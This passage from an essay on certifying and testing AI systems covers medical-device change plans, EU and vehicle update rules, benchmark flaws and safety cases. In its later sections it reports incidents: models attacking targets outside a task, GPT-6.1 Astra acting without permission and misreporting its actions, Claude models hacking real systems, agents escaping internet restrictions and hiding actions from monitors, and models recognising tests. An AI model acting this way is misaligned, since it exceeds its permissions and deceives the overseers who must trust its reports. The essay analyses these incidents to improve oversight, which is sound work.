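The limit on false alarms matters as much as the one on missed cases. At a hospital that took 10,000 chest X-rays a year, 100 of which showed a collapsed lung, a version that found 94% of cases instead of 92% would catch two more a year. If its false-alarm rate also rose from 10% to 15%, it would raise 495 more false alarms.

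An overall score can also hide a decline in one group. Suppose 50 of the 500 positive X-rays come from the older of the two machines, and the current version finds 46 of these and 414 of the others. A new version might find 36 and 424. The total would still be 460, so the new version would pass despite being much worse on the older machine. The plan should therefore set a minimum score for each machine. With only 50 positive cases from the older one, the company would probably need more test images.

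Testing many versions on the same test set also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A version that really finds only 90% of cases has about an 8% chance of finding at least 460 of the 500. If the company tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. The real chance would be lower because versions of the same network make similar mistakes. The plan should still limit the number of attempts and specify when the company must replace the test images.

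### What happens to devices after clearance

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority have change plans, so the research on recalls is mostly about devices without them.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. This suggests that some problems get through clearance and soon appear in use. The study didn't compare devices with and without change plans, so it doesn't show whether the plans help.

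Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault, and a gradual fall in accuracy may go unnoticed if a hospital doesn't keep checking the software against confirmed diagnoses. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, trained networks on data from one hospital site to detect collapsed lungs and found that they did substantially worse at other sites. Update after update could therefore pass a fixed test set from one hospital and still work badly elsewhere.

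### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or one that alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance in its technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The Act therefore allows for online learning, which EASA currently refuses.

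This resembles an FDA change plan, but often has no outside reviewer. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as software that selects job applicants, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A company can therefore both write and approve a broad plan. Regulators may object after the updated system is in use.

An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Lawmakers postponed them largely because the supporting standards were late. The European Commission originally wanted these standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until that October.

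A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. Without such standards, a provider that retrains a model has little guidance on whether the change "affects compliance". The Act also gives companies a reason to delay improvements, because a system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

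The Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to aircraft or cars, but legislators must take them into account when they write the rules for each sector. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to this part of the Act.

### Software updates for cars

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles in the EU, Japan and many other places, but not the United States. The approval authority first checks the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, such as the brakes or steering. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release the update without asking the authority again. Otherwise, the authority may have to extend the approval or grant a new one.

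The regulation uses identification numbers to link approvals to software. For example, the number for steering identifies the software that contributes to the car's approval under UN Regulation 79, the steering rule. An inspector can read the number to check that the car has approved software. The manufacturer must also protect updates from tampering and ensure that a failed installation leaves the car in a safe state.

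Like continuous authorisation, this allows quick releases because the authority has already examined the process. It works well for a new map or music player, which doesn't affect an approved system. A retrained pedestrian detector is harder to classify. The automatic braking system might still stop for the dummy in the official test but react later than before to real people in dark clothes. The manufacturer could then conclude that the update doesn't affect the approval, even though the car has become less safe. Regulation 156 governs how manufacturers manage and install updates, so any requirement for evidence about the detector has to come from other rules.

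### How wide a plan should be

A narrow plan saves little time. If the X-ray company wants to make 12 changes over three years and 8 of them involve new machines, patients or uses, its plan covers only 4. It could instead ask the FDA to allow any machine and any type of network, but the FDA would then be approving versions that nobody has built or examined.

The risk depends on what the tests can detect. Reviewers could reasonably allow a different type of network, because the same X-rays and pass marks would still test its accuracy. They shouldn't allow a new X-ray machine if the test set has no images from it, even if the code stays the same. It is generally safer to let developers change the software than the conditions of use.

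A plan could still cover new machines by requiring the company to collect 500 positive X-rays from each one and pass the same test. But if a machine takes 100 chest X-rays a day and 1% show a collapsed lung, one hospital would need 500 days to collect them. Ten hospitals would need 50 days, less than the FDA's 90-day target, though radiologists would still have to confirm the labels.

Even a good score leaves some behaviour unexamined. A new type of network might miss fewer cases overall but overlook large, obvious ones that doctors expected the software to catch. A radiologist could review the 40 or so missed X-rays before each release, which would take hours rather than months. I think any plan that lets a company replace the whole network should include this review.

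A proof that covers a range of weights would avoid part of this trade-off, but it would need a definition of a collapsed lung in pixels, which is as hard to write as one for a pedestrian. A wide plan for this device therefore has to rely on the test images and the people who check the mistakes.

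## Testing general-purpose models before and after fielding

The FDA can approve future versions of a neural network that reads X-rays in advance because the network does a single task and radiologists can count its mistakes. General-purpose language models are harder to approve this way because the same model may be used both to summarise maintenance logs and to suggest targets.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why traditional assurance works poorly for general-purpose models. Developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover only afterwards what it can do. Many tasks have no agreed correct answer to test against. The organisation that owns the fielded system often doesn't control the model inside it, which the vendor may update without notice. The model's behaviour also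 varies with the prompts and tools around it.

Suppose an army depot uses a language model to read mechanics' notes and draft orders for spare parts. It has instructions to ask the mechanic whenever a part number is missing. If someone drops that line while shortening the instructions, the model may start guessing and order the wrong parts, even though its version number and weights haven't changed.

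### What a certificate would have to name

A certificate for "the model" would therefore mean little. For the depot, it would need at least these entries:

| Item | Entry | A change that could make the test results out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with the vendor's safety filters | The vendor releases a new version |
| Configuration | The instructions, the settings and the documents it can search | Somebody edits the instructions |
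| Tools | It can read the parts catalogue and draft orders | The depot lets it send orders |
| Task | Ordering truck parts from notes in English | Officers ask it which trucks are safe to drive |
| Users | Supply clerks who check every draft | Mechanics use it without a clerk |

A policy engine could enforce the limit on tools, but people would have to keep watch over the task and the users.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show why the model's version matters. AISI gave OpenAI's models simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they attacked targets outside the task by tampering with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 never did this, GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did it in 29.2%. AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, but its results would still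 have been a poor guide to Astra's behaviour. AISI also ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the figures don't show how often the product would do the same, and the certificate has to name the filters as well as the version.

A narrow certificate makes testing practical. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 correct drafts in a row would support a claim of fewer than one wrong order in 1,000. If an expert needs two minutes to check each draft, testing a new version takes 100 hours, which a depot could manage every two months. Nobody can test a certificate covering "any question an officer might ask" this way, because unknown questions can't be fairly sampled.

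### How people test models now

The quickest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. If each of 5,000 questions takes 10 seconds and the computer runs 50 at a time, the test takes about 17 minutes. Finding suitable questions and correct answers takes much longer.

In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a model misbehave. AI companies red-team their own models, and government bodies such as AISI test some models before release.

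Companies can also widen access in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes starting a new model in sealed research environments, then giving OpenAI's employees access, and then releasing it to the public. The model must pass a safety review before each move.

Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which lightweight detectors check every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

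Independent assessment is much slower. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers. The four-month stay is about four times as long as the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting a new model. OpenAI has recently released a model about every 65 days, so it may release one or two more before Apollo finishes.

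OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### The Pentagon's reliance on vendors' benchmarks

The Pentagon mostly uses benchmark results that vendors supply, an arrangement that War on the Rocks calls "rent-a-bench". Vendors have an incentive to choose tests on which their models do well. Even a general score from fairly chosen tests is weak evidence of how well a model will handle the depot's orders, because reliability varies so much between tasks. On HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark for invented facts, leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do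 better, but the depot would still need to test them on its own task.

The most recent public test results for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, date from 2024. According to War on the Rocks, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time.

These figures predate the campaign in which Central Command used Claude through Maven, and they cover only object recognition, which is one part of choosing a target. They therefore don't show how accurate the system is now, and nobody outside the programme has newer figures. A tool that makes more mistakes than an analyst can still be useful if people have time to check its work. But intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 analysts shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

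### Tests that can no longer measure the models

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats results above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours that spring. The test could no longer reliably distinguish a model that manages 20-hour tasks from one that manages 100-hour tasks, which matters when deciding how closely to supervise a model. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them and pay experts to spend days completing them.

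Other benchmarks contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Ma and colleagues had already found that other tests in the benchmark accepted wrong repairs.

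Models can also recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a lot since then. AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have affected Astra's behaviour in the tests.

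A dangerous model can look safe if it recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but never breaks it when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will see a failure rate of 0.4%, or 4 failures in 1,000 runs instead of 20. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. Testers can do better by replaying real work or by checking a random sample of what the model does in use.

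David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before resigning, argues that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after release (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). He is right, but tests can still find enough wrong with a model to stop its release.

### What testing stopped in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, or misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but this persistence conflicted with staying within its permissions.

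For a certifier, this is encouraging evidence that a vendor's own tests can stop a product. It also shows that a newer version can be worse in ways that matter, since Astra 6.1 did worse than Astra 6 on honesty about its actions. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. A customer can't assume a vendor under more commercial pressure would decide the same way.

Tests can also cause harm. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) explains that the models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could see what they could do. A mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic blames both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit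 of a narrow task.

CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and resumed them on 31 August. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that the company now requires outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate those models from the internet by default, check the environment beforehand and watch the models throughout. These rules are sensible, but during the halt customers could get no new independent evidence about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's next models.

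OpenAI had a similar problem during training on 20 September, when an agent got round its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause a run if they couldn't dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. Either this alert had a lower priority or the staff missed their target.

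OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set teams of agents to attack its defences, and that some of the agents escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, published a review from earlier in the year, in which they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

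### Safety cases as a condition of training or release

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

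Under the guidelines, the team responsible for a training run argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate. According to 卜's Chinese-language account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from outside the team then writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the team has to answer it. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The dissent resembles a counter-case in Assurance 2.0, and it is a good defence against confirmation bias if its author has enough time and access.

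One objection to the guidelines is that they apply to reinforcement learning and not to deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI partly answered this in November, when it described safety reviews before internal and external release. But a vendor's safety case can't cover everything its customers build. The 2024 proposal explicitly leaves out companies that build products on somebody else's model, so the depot would still need its own safety case for its instructions, tools and clerks.

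Another objection is that nobody understands these models well enough to write a sound safety case. OpenAI accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that following every guideline would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also worries about relying on lists of known risks, a weakness that Holloway and Graydon's example of the missing hazard illustrates. The best reply is that a written argument with gaps is easier to challenge than an unwritten one, but this holds only if leaders are willing to stop a run when the gaps are serious.

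Some safety cases rest on inability, the claim that a model can't do a particular kind of harm. This claim holds only until a more capable model arrives, and a test on which models already get top scores can't detect when that happens. A model that recognises the test could also hide what it can do. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to measure how often models recognise tests and to set a level at which training must stop.

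Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they leave open who would enforce this and what governments would do.

They suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

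perplexity = exp(− average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and a better model might score 8. Computers can calculate this quickly for any new version. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, because OpenAI calculates them with internal code. A regulator would need to run its own measurement on text that the companies hadn't seen.

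### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want proof to replace much of current testing. Their approach needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

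Suppose an AI system decides when a large battery should supply an electricity grid. The battery holds 60 megawatt-hours (MWh), and the specification requires it to keep at least 20 for emergencies. The world model assumes that the battery loses up to 5% of the energy it releases, so after it delivers E megawatt-hours:

energy left ≥ 60 − E / 0.95

If the AI proposes to deliver 40 MWh, the battery could fall to 17.9, so the verifier rejects the plan. It accepts any plan up to 38 MWh. The AI can be a network far too large for a neural-network verifier, because the proof is about the plan, not the network's weights. As with a runtime monitor, the operator could replace the AI every month and keep the rest of the system, but here the verifier checks a whole plan before anyone acts on it.

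The world model may be wrong even if the proof contains no mistake. If an ageing battery loses 10%, for example, delivering 38 MWh leaves only 17.8 MWh. Engineers can measure a battery's losses and allow a margin, but they have no equations for how a commander will react to a persuasive summary or what a patient will do with medical advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to allow for uncertainty and AI to help people write them. This would make the approach practical for more physical systems. But people would still have much to check, since many AI-written specifications failed the audit by Ma and colleagues even though each described only a single bug.

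ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Certifiers would learn most from a demonstration on a working system, such as the battery, in which operators replace the AI several times. They could then count how many old proofs still apply and how many useful plans the verifier rejects, and check whether the battery ever drops below its reserve.
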